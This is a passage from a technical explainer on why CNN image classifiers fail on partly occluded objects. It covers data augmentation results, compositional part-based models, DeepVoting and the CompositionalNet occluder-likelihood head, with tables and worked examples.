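This was close to true for VGG-16 when patches were more than about 30 pixels apart. The deeper networks deviated more, which indicates that they combined information over longer distances.

This is good evidence that VGG-16 made little use of arrangement in ImageNet photographs, but it does not show that this weakness causes errors under occlusion. A network that combines patches independently can't use position to reject a wheel-like shape in the wrong place, so it should be vulnerable to misleading objects. But covering one patch doesn't alter the evidence from distant patches, which should make the network more robust. Ignoring arrangement could therefore increase or reduce errors, depending on the occluder.

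In the digit experiment, VGG-16 did much worse when the boxes covered the left half of the picture than when they covered the right. If a network ignored position completely, the side would matter only because of the information lost. Digits consist of similar strokes in different arrangements, so a network trained on them probably has to use position more than one trained on photographs. Whether a CNN behaves like a bag of local features may therefore depend on its training pictures as well as its design.

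### Does human vision work differently?

Unlike most of these networks, the human brain also sends signals back from later stages of visual processing to earlier ones. Xiao and colleagues cite several neuroscience studies indicating that these feedback connections, and connections within the same stage, are important for recognising partly occluded objects. Researchers have suggested that these connections fill in missing information or direct attention to the useful parts of a scene.

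Ordinary CNNs are feed-forward, so information passes through their layers in only one direction. Tsotsos argues in Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* that they therefore can't notice that a scene is confusing and look again, as people can. The participants in Zhu and colleagues' experiment had time for a second look, but the experiment did not measure whether it helped.

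The findings about the brain don't show that an artificial network needs feedback to handle occlusion. A network with a fixed number of feedback passes is equivalent to a longer feed-forward network whose later stages repeat the earlier calculations. Feedback may be a more efficient way for the brain to do something that a network can do differently. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, partial matching without feedback produced nearly all of the improvement, but the experiment tested only one artificial form of feedback, which may have little in common with the biological kind.

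### Training on occluded pictures

If unfamiliar occlusions cause errors, the obvious cure is to train on pictures of occluded objects. Collecting enough photographs would be slow, so researchers usually alter existing pictures, which is called data augmentation. The following methods are simple to apply, but a network learns different things from each.

CutOut masks random squares in the training pictures and leaves the labels unchanged. According to Roboflow, a company that makes computer-vision tools, CutOut's inventors first tried removing the features to which a network responded most strongly, but found that random squares worked just as well. The vehicle experiments used squares of 70 by 70 pixels, enough to cover about a tenth of a 224 by 224 picture. A network trained with CutOut learns to classify pictures with some of the evidence missing, but plain squares give it little practice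 with misleading objects.

CutMix replaces part of one picture with part of another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. If the first picture still occupies a share λ of the result, the training target is

*y* = λ*y*_A + (1 − λ)*y*_B

For example, a car picture with 30% of its area taken from a bus picture has a target of 0.7 for "car" and 0.3 for "bus". This encourages the network to recognise a car from the part still visible. But it also rewards the network for reporting the bus, when the vehicle tests require it to ignore the occluder.

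CutPaste, which Kortylewski and colleagues introduced in 2020, is closer to what those tests require. It covers vehicles with the same four types of occluder as Occluded-Vehicles and keeps their labels, so the network has to give the same answer whatever the occluder looks like. Adding one copy of each picture for each type of occluder makes the training set five times as large.

Kortylewski and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 on COCO vehicles with and without these methods and tested it on photographs with real occluders. The longer 2020 article repeats the comparison for CutPaste and adds ResNet-50 and ResNeXt.

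| Network and training | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, no augmentation | 99.1% | 88.7% | 78.8% | 63.0% | 82.4% |
| VGG-16, CutOut | 99.3% | 90.9% | 87.5% | 75.3% | 88.3% |
| VGG-16, CutPaste | 99.3% | 92.3% | 89.9% | 80.8% | 90.6% |
| ResNet-50, no augmentation | 99.6% | 92.7% | 86.9% | 67.1% | 86.6% |
| ResNet-50, CutPaste | 99.6% | 94.1% | 92.5% | 84.9% | 92.8% |
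| ResNeXt, no augmentation | 99.5% | 92.9% | 87.6% | 73.9% | 88.5% |
| ResNeXt, CutPaste | 99.6% | 94.5% | 93.1% | 89.0% | 94.1% |

CutPaste reduced the average error rate of all three networks by almost half, without making them worse on unoccluded vehicles. At L3, ResNeXt went from 54 correct answers out of 73 to 65. The L3 sample is small, but all three networks gained at least 11 correct answers on it and also improved on the larger L1 and L2 samples. CutOut helped VGG-16 substantially too, even though the blank squares CutOut adds look nothing like pedestrians or poles.

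Some of the gain from CutPaste could come from the extra training on a larger set. CutOut is a partial check because it normally alters pictures without adding any, and VGG-16 still gained 5.9 points on average with it. Occlusion in the training pictures therefore probably accounts for much of the improvement, but a network trained equally long on unaltered pictures would have made the comparison cleaner.

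### Is the limitation fundamental?

CutPaste prevented about half of the errors with a small and rather crude sample of occlusions. It used only four types of artificial occluder, and the test photographs contained real ones that the networks had not seen during fine-tuning. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that augmentation can't work because there are too many possible occlusions.

The improvement also shows that an ordinary head can become better at handling occluders without a special mechanism for them. The networks kept the same architecture, so their poor results without augmentation came partly from their training. Kortylewski and colleagues suggest that ImageNet pretraining may also have given ResNeXt's features some resistance to real occlusion, which carries over less well to artificial occluders.

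Kortylewski and colleagues interpreted their results less favourably, calling the effect of augmentation "limited" in the shorter 2020 paper and poor robustness a "fundamental limitation" of current approaches in the introduction to the longer article. Yet in discussing the results in the longer article, they acknowledged that ResNet-50 and especially ResNeXt became "significantly more robust". The stronger wording suited VGG-16 better, since it misclassified almost a fifth of vehicles at L3 even with CutPaste.

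ResNeXt trained with augmentation also still had trouble with occlusion, misclassifying 11% of vehicles at L3 but only 0.4% at L0. CompositionalNets trained with the same augmentation did slightly better. This suggests that augmentation is an effective but incomplete remedy for vehicles, and that any alternative design has to beat an augmented network to justify its extra complexity.

CutOut looks much weaker in a harder test from the same article. Kortylewski and colleagues trained ResNeXt with CutOut on 25 ImageNet classes, then covered the test objects with objects cut from other photographs. Accuracy fell from 98.6% on unoccluded objects to 69.2% at L1 and 20.7% at L3. They did not report results for the same network without CutOut, so the method may still have helped, but it clearly didn't solve the problem. They also did not test CutPaste here, although it would have given the network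 practice with pasted objects.

### Other ways of augmenting the data

Work with other kinds of pictures also suggests that training on some occlusions can help with others. *Learning Robust Object Recognition Using Composed Scenes from Generative Models* (2017) fine-tuned separate networks on different types of occlusion and tested each network on all the types. It found some transfer between types and suggested that the transfer depends on what the occlusions have in common. This agrees with the digit experiment, in which changing the occluders' filling did little harm in the half of the picture where the network had been trained with occluders.

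*Deep Feature Augmentation for Occluded Image Classification* (2020) describes a method that augments a network's features instead of its input pictures. For each occlusion pattern, it needs only 250 pairs of pictures with and without the occluder. These pairs came from 50 classes that weren't used to test the network, yet the method raised ResNet-50's accuracy on occluded pictures by 11.21% on average. Evidently, information about how an occluder affects some kinds of object helped with others. This could make the method useful when it isn't possible to collect examples of every object behind every occluder.

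Augmentation can improve accuracy on ordinary photographs too. Fong and Vedaldi (2019), in *Occlusions for Effective Data Augmentation in Image Classification*, note that previous attempts had shown no benefit for classification on large datasets. They got better results on ImageNet with large networks such as ResNet-50 by using batch augmentation, which puts several altered copies of a picture into the same training step. Their explanation is that networks tend to depend on easily recognised parts, such as faces and distinctive textures. Hiding some of those parts during training should encourage a network to use the rest of the object.

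The benefits don't extend to every task. In *Tilting at windmills*, Pytel, Kayhan and van Gemert conclude that data augmentation does not help with occlusion in human pose estimation, where a network has to locate body parts such as the nose or elbows. This may be because a pose estimator has to locate an elbow even when it is hidden, whereas a classifier can ignore a hidden wheel if the rest of the car is clear.

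The more recent *D-Feat Occlusions* (2025) deals with missing parts using diffusion models, which are generative models that learn to produce pictures by removing noise. It hypothesises that a model able to reconstruct noisy or missing pixels also has features that represent what might lie behind an occluder. Augmentation with these features made both convolutional networks and vision transformers more robust to simulated and real occlusion. Vision transformers split a picture into patches and share information among all of them, so they can combine distant parts of an object from their first layers. Since both types of network improved, the result suggests that augmentation is still useful with a newer architecture.

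Masked-image pretraining similarly hides patches of a picture and trains a network to reconstruct them, so the network practises inferring the rest of an object from its visible parts. But the hidden patches are blank or absent, whereas a real occluder, such as a pedestrian or lamp post, has features of its own. Such pretraining should therefore help more with missing evidence than with the false evidence an occluder adds, unless later training also includes realistic occluders.

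## What is a compositional model, and how was it joined to deep networks?

A compositional model represents an object as a set of parts, each with an expected position. A car photographed from the side has a wheel at the lower left, another at the lower right, windows above them and a headlight at one end. To classify a picture, a program checks for each part near its expected position and combines the evidence. If the rear wheel is hidden, the other parts may still be enough to identify the car, since few other objects have a headlight, windows and a wheel in that arrangement.

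Kortylewski and colleagues point out that listing the parts explicitly lets the model switch off any part that doesn't fit the picture and lets people check which parts led to the answer.

Some researchers also call CNNs compositional because they build complex features out of simpler ones. *Deep Nets* argues that this is a very different sense of the word. A CNN has no list of parts and positions, so it has no obvious "wheel" component to switch off when something covers the wheel.

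### From templates to and-or graphs

The idea is much older than modern CNNs. In 1973 Martin Fischler and Robert Elschlager proposed recognising objects by the relative positions of a few matched templates. Later programs detected the eyes, nose and mouth separately, then judged from their positions whether they formed a face. Deformable part models, which were among the best object detectors around 2010, let each part move away from its expected position at a cost:

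part score = max_δ [ match(*a* + δ) − cost(δ) ]

Here *a* is the expected position and δ is the displacement. A wheel slightly further back than usual loses a little of its score, so one template can fit cars of different lengths.

In an and-or graph, an "and" node splits an object into its parts, and an "or" node offers a choice between versions, such as different viewpoints. In *Learning And-Or Model to Represent Context and Occlusion for Car Detection*, Wu, Li and Zhu (2015) used such a graph to detect cars partly hidden by other cars. They placed three computer-drawn cars on a small grid and recorded which of 17 parts of the central car remained visible from different viewpoints. From these records they learned which parts tend to be hidden together.

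They measured average precision, which is 100% when a detector finds every object without false alarms. On photographs of parked cars, the graph scored 65.3% and a deformable part model scored 52.0%. An earlier version of the graph, which did not model neighbouring cars together, scored 57.8%, so over half of the improvement came after the researchers added this context.

In their longer 2020 article, Kortylewski and colleagues say that none of the earlier and-or graphs they review, including this one, modelled occluders explicitly or was tested at different levels of occlusion. This is a little unfair to Wu and colleagues, who modelled cars hiding other cars and used a test with easy, moderate and hard subsets that differed partly in occlusion. But their graph contained a fixed list of occlusion patterns, 32 in its largest version, and a tree trunk across the middle of a car might match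 none of them.

The more serious weakness of these models was their features. A wheel has very different pixel values in shadow and in sunlight, and a model built directly on pixels has to account for such differences itself. Some researchers used only edges, which leave out most of an object's appearance. Wu and colleagues used histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), a hand-designed summary of the directions in which brightness changes within small blocks. HOG is less sensitive to lighting than raw pixels, but it doesn't learn from data which patterns matter.

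In 2017 Wang and colleagues observed that a grammar of sentences can start from words, but that nobody had an equivalent list of building blocks for images.

*Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) shows that parts helped, but replacing hand-made features with CNN features helped more. A deformable part model using HOG had a mean average precision of 33.7%, which fell to 25.2% without the parts. A version using CNN features scored 45.2%, although it treated those features as shared parts instead of learning separate ones. Wu and colleagues listed reliance on HOG as one of their own model's two main limitations and suggested using CNN features instead.

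### Finding parts inside a CNN

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, found a way to get building blocks from a network that had already learned to classify images. They ran pictures of one type of vehicle through VGG-16, took feature vectors from the fourth pooling step and scaled each vector to length 1. They ignored where in the picture each vector came from and sorted the vectors into groups with an algorithm called k-means. It assigns each vector to the nearest of *K* centres, moves each centre to the average of its group and repeats. This reduces the total squared distance

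Σₚ min_v ‖*f*ₚ − *c*_v‖²

where *c*_v is the centre of group *v*. About 200 groups per type of vehicle worked well.

The researchers called these groups visual concepts. Many matched recognisable parts, such as wheels or windows, although nobody had labelled any parts for the algorithm. Judging by eye, the researchers estimated that about 70% of the visual concepts contained patches that looked alike, compared with about 30% of the network's individual filters.

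They also tested the concepts as part detectors, counting a detection wherever a feature vector was close enough to a concept's centre. In the 2017 version of the test, the best concept for each part had a mean average precision of 53% on cars and 83% on bicycles, against 36% and 75% for the best single filter. Picking the best candidate after seeing the results inflates both scores, but probably more for the filters, since there were 512 of them and only about 200 concepts. A classifier trained with labels did better than either, scoring 58% on a separate set of car landmarks, against 45% for the concepts and 38% for the filters.

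The visual concepts do not correspond one-to-one with vehicle parts. One concept may respond to both side and front windows, while several others respond to different pieces of one wheel. Some respond to the sky around aeroplanes or the tracks under trains, so a model built from visual concepts can still use context. A program can still use these concepts because it needs patterns that recur in predictable places, whether or not they have names.

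### Voting for a hidden part

A detector can't find a wheel hidden behind a bush by its appearance, but the visible parts of the car still indicate where the wheel should be. *Detecting Semantic Parts on Partially Occluded Objects* uses these visible parts in a voting method, which learns from unoccluded vehicles where each part lies relative to nearby visual concepts.

When a concept fires, it votes for the part at each likely position. The strength of the vote is

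vote = 0.3 Λ + 0.7 log( *Fr*(Δ*p*) / *U* )

The first term measures how well the concept matches. Λ is the logarithm of how often a match this close occurs near the part, divided by how often it occurs elsewhere. The second term measures whether the part is in the right place. *Fr*(Δ*p*) is how often the training pictures had the part at that offset from the concept, and *U* is the average frequency over all offsets. The program sets negative votes to zero, then adds the votes of 45 concepts chosen for that part.

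A missing headlight therefore never counts against detecting a wheel. Wang and colleagues justify this rule with the saying that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". The rule makes sense when something may be hiding the headlight, but on a fully visible car, a missing headlight is evidence that something is wrong, and the method ignores it.

Distant clues were useful, since restricting votes to a smaller neighbourhood lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. Using 10 concepts instead of 45 lowered accuracy by 7.8 points.

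The researchers compared voting with Faster R-CNN, a standard detector that first proposes boxes likely to contain something and then classifies the contents of each. They trained both methods only on unoccluded vehicles. Voting scored lower than Faster R-CNN on fully visible vehicles and less than a point higher at each level of occlusion. The small lead at L3 came entirely from motorbikes and bicycles, with voting scoring 54.3% on bicycles against 37.7% for Faster R-CNN. Voting did worse on the other four types of vehicle.

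*DeepVoting* turned the method into two extra layers on top of VGG-16's fourth pooling layer. The first has 256 filters that act as visual concepts. The network sets their negative responses to zero and, during training, randomly discards half of the rest. This trains the network with missing evidence even though none of its training pictures are occluded.

The second layer does the voting, with filters that cover 15 by 15 grid positions. In a side view of a car, for example, the headlight is often about 64 pixels to the left of a wheel and 48 pixels above it, or four grid steps across and three up. A headlight in column 2, row 5 would add to the score for a wheel in column 6, row 8. Training adjusts both layers together, so nobody has to set the voting rules by hand. A visible concept can also lower the score for a part at an unlikely position, which it could not do in the 2017 method.

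The results below are mean average precision for finding parts, so they cannot be compared with the classification accuracies in earlier sections. DeepVoting+ is DeepVoting trained on whole photographs instead of cropped vehicles, which lets it use the vehicle's surroundings.

| Method | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting (2017) | 53.1% | 38.0% | 28.6% | 20.1% |
| Faster R-CNN, cropped vehicles | 58.0% | 37.6% | 28.2% | 19.2% |
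| Faster R-CNN, whole photographs | 73.6% | 48.3% | 35.0% | 23.0% |
| DeepVoting | 72.0% | 53.7% | 42.6% | 31.6% |
| DeepVoting+ | 74.0% | 58.0% | 46.9% | 35.2% |

The original voting method lost its lead once Faster R-CNN was trained on whole photographs. DeepVoting+ is the fairest comparison with that version of Faster R-CNN, since both could use context. The two were almost equal on unoccluded vehicles, but DeepVoting+ was 12.2 points ahead at L3. A general difference in quality can't explain that gap, so the result is good evidence that voting helps with occlusion.

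A further test showed that Faster R-CNN's errors at L3 came mostly from classifying the boxes. Its first stage still proposed a suitable box for 92.7% of the parts, and adding the correct box for every part raised its score only from 23.0% to 24.2%. A box around a hidden wheel mostly contains the occluder, whereas DeepVoting can draw on evidence from outside the box. In one example, DeepVoting located a licence plate completely hidden by a bird, partly by using a concept that responds to windscreens.

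DeepVoting detects parts but does not classify the vehicle. It uses a separately trained model for each of the six vehicle types. It also uses another network to estimate the vehicle's size, because the learned offsets are correct at only one scale. Classification required a model that could compare whole vehicles of different types.

### The 2019 dictionary-based model

Kortylewski and colleagues built such a model from the same ingredients. They grouped VGG-16's feature vectors into a dictionary of 600 parts, 50 for each of the twelve classes. At each position *p* in a new picture, the program compares the feature vector with every part *k*. It sets *b*_{p,k} to 1 if their similarity exceeds 0.45 and to 0 otherwise. The resulting map records which parts are present at each position.

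For every class *y*, the model learns a probability α_{p,k,y} that part *k* is present at position *p*. The probability of the whole map *B* is then

P(*B* | *y*) = Πₚ Π_k α_{p,k,y}^{b_{p,k}} (1 − α_{p,k,y})^{1 − b_{p,k}}

Each part contributes α if it is present and 1 − α if it is absent. Suppose a wheel part appears at a certain position in 80% of cars but only 1% of trains. Finding it there favours "car" by 0.8 to 0.01, or 80 to 1. Not finding it favours "train" by 0.99 to 0.2, or about 5 to 1. In this basic form, a hidden wheel therefore counts as evidence against "car", a problem the voting methods had avoided.

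The formula also treats the parts as independent once the class is known. That is a poor assumption for a three-dimensional object, because turning a car moves all its parts together. A single template would blur the front and side views into one.

Kortylewski and colleagues therefore gave each class four mixture components, each with its own set of probabilities. They first grouped training pictures with similar part maps. They then alternated between estimating the probabilities for each group and moving each picture to the group that fitted it best. The groups roughly separated buses by viewpoint, and tandems from ordinary bicycles. The 2020 article describes this kind of mixture as a simple two-layer and-or graph, in which each component combines parts and the class is a choice between components.

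To deal with hidden parts, the researchers added an occluder model, which gives the probability of the observed parts appearing in pictures without the target objects. It has no spatial arrangement and is the same for every class. At each position, the program uses whichever explanation fits better:

max{ 0.7 · P(*b*ₚ | object), 0.3 · P(*b*ₚ | occluder) }

The weights 0.7 and 0.3 express an assumption that any given position is more likely to show the object than an occluder.

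A made-up example with three positions shows the effect. A car is visible at the first two, and a bench covers the third.

| Explanation | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 (bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| Train | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Occluder | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Without the occluder model, the products are 0.0000001 for "car" and 0.000001 for "train", so the answer is wrong because the bench outweighs two good matches. With the occluder model, "car" gets 0.07 × 0.07 × 0.003 and "train" gets 0.007 × 0.007 × 0.007, which makes "car" about 43 times as likely. The occluder model limits how much any one position can count against a class. A position treated as occluded for every class has no effect on the choice.

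The researchers trained the model only on unoccluded vehicles, but they also learned an occluder model for each of the four types of occluder in the test: white boxes, noise, textures and pasted objects. The model therefore had some information about the occluders that VGG-16 did not have, which makes the comparison less even than it first appears.

In the complete system, the compositional model served as a backup. VGG-16 classified each picture first, and the system kept that answer if its probability was above 0.6. Otherwise the system used the compositional model's answer, on the reasoning that the CNN's low confidence may mean the object is occluded.

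### What each component contributed

Kortylewski and colleagues tested the system with different components removed. The averages cover all thirteen conditions of Occluded-Vehicles.

| Model | L0 | White boxes, L3 | Objects, L3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 alone | 98.6% | 50.2% | 42.7% | 75.6% |
| Single template | 94.6% | 22.5% | 78.1% | 77.3% |
| Single template + occluder model | 89.4% | 70.0% | 84.2% | 84.2% |
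| Four mixture components | 93.6% | 26.1% | 84.3% | 76.6% |
| Four components + occluder model | 92.1% | 70.2% | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| Four components + occluder model + VGG-16 | 98.3% | 71.6% | 87.2% | 89.5% |

The occluder model raised the average score the most, adding 6.9 points to the single template and 10.5 points to the four-component version. The mixture components raised the average only when combined with the occluder model, from 84.2% to 87.1%.

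The averages combine very different results for different types of occluder. At L3, the single template without an occluder model scored 35 points higher than VGG-16 when the occluders were pasted objects, but 28 points lower when they were white boxes. The occluder model was essential for white boxes but accounted for only a small part of the advantage with pasted objects. One possible explanation, which the researchers did not test, is that a cat's ear is about equally unlikely in every vehicle template and so does little to favour the wrong class, whereas a blank patch resembles something that belongs to one class, such as the sky around an aeroplane.

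The compositional models were more robust to occlusion but less accurate on fully visible vehicles. The best compositional model without VGG-16 classified 92.1% of them correctly, against VGG-16's 98.6%, so it made more than five times as many errors. Kortylewski and colleagues attribute this to how the models are trained. Compositional models learn to describe what each class looks like, whereas CNNs are trained directly to tell the classes apart. The occluder model also lowered accuracy at L0, probably because it lets the compositional model treat visible evidence against a wrong class as an occluder.

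The backup arrangement recovered almost all of this loss. The combined system scored 98.3% on unoccluded vehicles and did better than the compositional model alone in all thirteen conditions. VGG-16's confidence was evidently a useful guide to whether its answers were right. The arrangement would work less well with a CNN that was confident in its mistakes, because the system would then never use the backup to correct them.

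The combined system also outperformed VGG-16 on handwritten digits, raising average accuracy from 50.4% to 69.4%. But at L3 it recognised only 41–44% of the digits, compared with 64.0% for people. On digits, at least, a compositional model with an occluder model fell well short of using all the visible information.

The full system's average lead on vehicles shrinks to about six points against the better-trained VGG-16 from 2020, and the single template with an occluder model has almost no advantage over that network.

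The design also relied on features that VGG-16 had learned independently of the compositional model, which reduced them to ones and zeros and could not improve them. The 2020 successor, CompositionalNet, replaced the CNN's usual head with a compositional model so that both could train together.

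## How does a CompositionalNet recognise a half-hidden vehicle?

The head of a CompositionalNet works much like the 2019 dictionary-based model. It compares the feature map with several spatial templates for each class, treats the positions that fit badly as occluded, and chooses the class whose template fits best overall.

The 2019 model differs from the 2020 CompositionalNet mainly in that it first reduced each feature vector to ones and zeros. In *Localizing Occluders with Compositional Convolutional Networks*, Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2019) pointed out that this step discards information that helps tell an object from an occluder, and prevents the head and the backbone from being trained together. A small change in a feature usually leaves the ones and zeros unchanged, so there is no signal during training for which way to adjust the backbone's weights. They replaced the ones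 and zeros with a probability distribution over the original features, which the 2020 CompositionalNet also uses.

### Comparing features with parts

The backbone supplies a feature vector *f*ₚ at each position *p*. For VGG-16, each vector has 512 numbers. The head divides each vector by its length, so that ‖*f*ₚ‖ = 1. All the vectors then lie on the surface of a sphere and differ only in direction. Sun, Kortylewski and Yuille (2020) explain in *Amodal Segmentation through Out-of-Task and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that giving the vectors equal length makes the model's parameters easier to estimate in so many dimensions.

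Each part *k* has a vMF kernel μ_k, which is also a vector of length 1. It points in the typical direction of the feature vectors for that part. The product μ_k · *f*ₚ measures how similar the two directions are. It equals 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The von Mises-Fisher distribution converts this similarity into a likelihood:

p(*f*ₚ | *k*) = exp(σ μ_k · *f*ₚ) / Z(σ)

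σ controls how quickly the likelihood falls as the directions diverge, and Z(σ) is a constant that makes the total probability over the sphere equal 1. Kortylewski and colleagues call σ a variance, although a larger σ means a narrower distribution. They set it to 30 for every kernel, which makes the likelihood very sensitive to small differences in similarity. A feature vector with a similarity of 0.9 to a kernel has a likelihood e³, or about 20, times as high as one with a similarity of 0.8, and about 163,000 times as high as one with a similarity of 0.5.

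Using one fixed σ also avoids the need to compute Z(σ), which is hard in hundreds of dimensions. If Z(σ) is the same for every kernel, it cannot change which explanation fits best. However, every part then gets the same tolerance. Side panels, which come in many colours and designs, probably vary more than tyres, and the model can allow for that only by using several kernels for one kind of part.

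### Where the parts belong

The kernels describe what parts look like, but not where they occur. That is the job of the mixing weights. For a given template, the weight α_{p,k} describes how far part *k* accounts for the features usually found at position *p*. The weights at each position add up to 1, and the likelihood of the observed features under the template is

*E*ₚ = Σ_k α_{p,k} p(*f*ₚ | *k*)

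Suppose a template for the side view of a bus has, at the lower left, a weight of 0.6 for a wheel, 0.3 for a wheel arch and 0.1 for road. If the features there have likelihoods of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 under those three kernels, *E*ₚ is 0.54 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.61. The same wheel in a place where the template gave wheels a weight of 0.01 would contribute only 0.009 to *E*ₚ.

The 2019 model gave every part its own probability of being present at each position, so the absence of hundreds of parts also counted as evidence. A CompositionalNet instead models the single feature vector at each position with a combination of weighted kernels, so an absent part has no separate effect.

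All the classes share the same kernels and differ only in their mixing weights, so a wheel kernel can serve cars, buses and motorbikes. A template still needs a weight for every kernel at every grid position. VGG-16's fourth pooling step produces a 14 by 14 grid, so with 512 kernels, a template for that grid has about 100,000 weights.

As in the 2019 model, each class has four mixture components, which are templates for roughly different viewpoints, each with its own weights. Before training, the program groups the pictures of each class according to which kernels respond at which positions. Kortylewski and colleagues reason that vehicles with a similar viewpoint and shape should produce similar patterns. If nothing is hidden, the likelihood of the whole feature map *F* under one template is the product over all positions:

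P(*F* | template) = Πₚ *E*ₚ

### Letting an occluder explain some positions

The occluder models use the same kernels but have no spatial arrangement. Occluder model *n* has a single set of weights β_{n,k}, which describe how often each part appears anywhere in ordinary images. There are five such models, and the head keeps the best of them at each position:

*O*ₚ = max_n Σ_k β_{n,k} p(*f*ₚ | *k*)

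The program learns these weights by grouping features from random photographs that contain none of the target objects. Some of the five occluder models mainly describe plain patches, and others textured ones. In the longer 2020 article, Kortylewski and colleagues report that five models worked slightly better than one. They describe a trade-off between fitting typical occluders well and being general enough to cover whatever the templates can't explain.

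Learning from random photographs also makes the tests fairer than in 2019, because the occluder models no longer depend on the test's own occluders.

The full probability model includes the prior probability π that any given position is occluded. The value for each position is then

max{ (1 − π) *E*ₚ, π *O*ₚ }

If π is 0.3, for example, the model chooses the occluder explanation only when *O*ₚ is more than 2.3 times *E*ₚ. Kortylewski and colleagues say they fix the prior in advance, but they leave it out of the formula for the score, which takes the larger of *E*ₚ and *O*ₚ. This is equivalent to setting π to 0.5. Sun and colleagues keep the prior in their version and describe it as a rough measure of how much occlusion the algorithm should be able to handle.

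Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020) call the result a robust likelihood in *Robust Object Detection under Occlusion with Context-Aware CompositionalNets*. In statistics, a robust method limits the influence of a few data points that don't fit. Here, the value at a position cannot fall below *O*ₚ, however badly the template fits.

### A worked example

Suppose a picture has only four positions. A bus is visible at the first two, and a metal railing that looks a little like a bicycle frame covers the other two. The numbers in this example are invented, and the calculation leaves out the prior.

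| Explanation | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 (railing) | Position 4 (railing) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.000056 |
| Bicycle | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0009 |
| Occluder | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | – |
| Larger of bus and occluder | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0224 |
| Larger of bicycle and occluder | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0036 |

Without the occluder model, "bicycle" is about 16 times as likely as "bus", because the two covered positions favour "bicycle" by 900 to 1 while the two visible ones favour "bus" by 56 to 1. With the occluder model, "bus" is about six times as likely as "bicycle". The covered positions now favour "bicycle" by only 2.25 to 1, while the visible ones favour "bus" by 14 to 1. The visible positions favour "bus" less than before because the occluder model can also account for features there that fit "bicycle" badly.

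A position that looks occluded under one template but fits another still favours the second. The railing therefore counts as some evidence for a bicycle, so the common description of a CompositionalNet as ignoring the occluder is only approximately true.

The example also shows why the occluder model mustn't fit too badly or too well. If its likelihood were below about 0.04 at every position, "bicycle" would win again, because the covered positions would still count too heavily against "bus". At 0.7, "bus" would be only 1.14 times as likely as "bicycle", and from 0.8 upwards the two would tie, because the occluder model would fit every position at least as well as either vehicle model. With the 2019 prior, which gave the object a weight of 0.7 and the occluder 0.3, "bus" would still win, but it would be 4.6 times as likely as "bicycle" instead of 6.2.

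### Adding or multiplying

The worked example multiplies the values for the four positions, as the probability model requires. Programs usually add logarithms instead, because a product of many small numbers can become too small for a computer to represent. The two methods always rank the templates in the same order. The score for template *m* of class *y* would then be

Σₚ log max(*E*ₚ, *O*ₚ)

But the formula that Kortylewski and colleagues give for the score has no logarithm:

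*s*_y^m = Σₚ max(*E*ₚ, *O*ₚ)

The published conference version has the same formula. In the longer article, Kortylewski and colleagues call the score a log-probability, but they still add the values without taking their logarithms. This may be only a notational slip. The equations alone don't show which version of the formula produced the published results.

The difference matters because adding raw likelihoods already gives some protection against occlusion. A very poor match can bring a product close to zero, but it lowers a sum by at most what a good match at that position would have added. In the example, the likelihoods add up to 1.52 for "bus" and 0.80 for "bicycle", so "bus" scores higher even without an occluder model. With the occluder model, the sums are 1.9 and 1.0.

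If the experiments used the raw sum, some of the robustness of CompositionalNets may come from adding the likelihoods rather than from modelling occluders explicitly.

A raw sum is also more vulnerable to a single very strong match, which can outweigh several moderate ones. The vMF likelihood is a density, so it can exceed 1. Suppose part of the railing matched the bicycle template with a likelihood of 1.5 at position 3. With the occluder model, the sum for "bicycle" would rise to 2.2, above the 1.9 for "bus", but the product would be 0.018, still below the 0.0224 for "bus". Because σ is 30, small differences in similarity produce large differences in likelihood, so a few positions could easily dominate a raw sum.

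### One pass through the network

None of these calculations depends on the result of a later one, so a CompositionalNet can classify a picture in a single forward pass, like an ordinary CNN. The table shows the steps for features from VGG-16's fourth pooling layer and the twelve classes of PASCAL3D+, where *K* is the number of kernels.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the picture through the backbone | 14 × 14 feature vectors |
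| 2 | Compare every vector with every kernel and apply the vMF formula | 14 × 14 × *K* part likelihoods |
| 3 | Combine them using the mixing weights of each template | 48 grids of *E*ₚ, four for each class |
| 4 | Combine them using the occluder weights and keep the best of the five models | One grid of *O*ₚ |
| 5 | Take the larger of *E*ₚ and *O*ₚ at each position and combine the positions | 48 template scores |
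| 6 | Keep the highest template score for each class | 12 class scores |

Step 2 applies each kernel to every position in the same way, so the comparison is an ordinary convolution with filters that cover one grid position. Steps 3 and 4 are weighted sums. The network needs only one pass, whereas TDAPNet estimates where the occluder is, feeds its position weights back to an early layer and runs again from there.

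Even so, in the longer article, Kortylewski and colleagues found that training and classification took two to three times as long as with a standard head, depending on the backbone. They had not optimised their program for speed, whereas companies and researchers have worked hard to speed up standard networks.

The single pass is possible because the model decides separately at each position whether something hides the object. There are 2¹⁹⁶, or about 10⁵⁹, ways to label 196 positions as visible or occluded. But if the positions are independent, the best overall labelling combines the best choice at each position, so finding it takes only 196 comparisons per template.

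### The occlusion map

The same comparison shows where the network has treated the vehicle as hidden. Once it has chosen the best template, it can calculate an occlusion score at each position:

occlusion score = log( *O*ₚ / *E*ₚ )

The full version multiplies *O*ₚ by π and *E*ₚ by 1 − π. The score is positive where the occluder explanation fits better and negative where the template does. In the example, the scores under the bus template are about −1.4, −1.3, 3.0 and 3.0, so the map correctly marks the two positions that the railing covers.

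Under the bicycle template, the scores are 0.7, 0.7, −0.4 and −0.4. This map marks the visible parts of the bus as an occluder and the railing as part of a bicycle. When the classification is wrong, an occlusion map can therefore look reasonable but have the vehicle and the occluder swapped.

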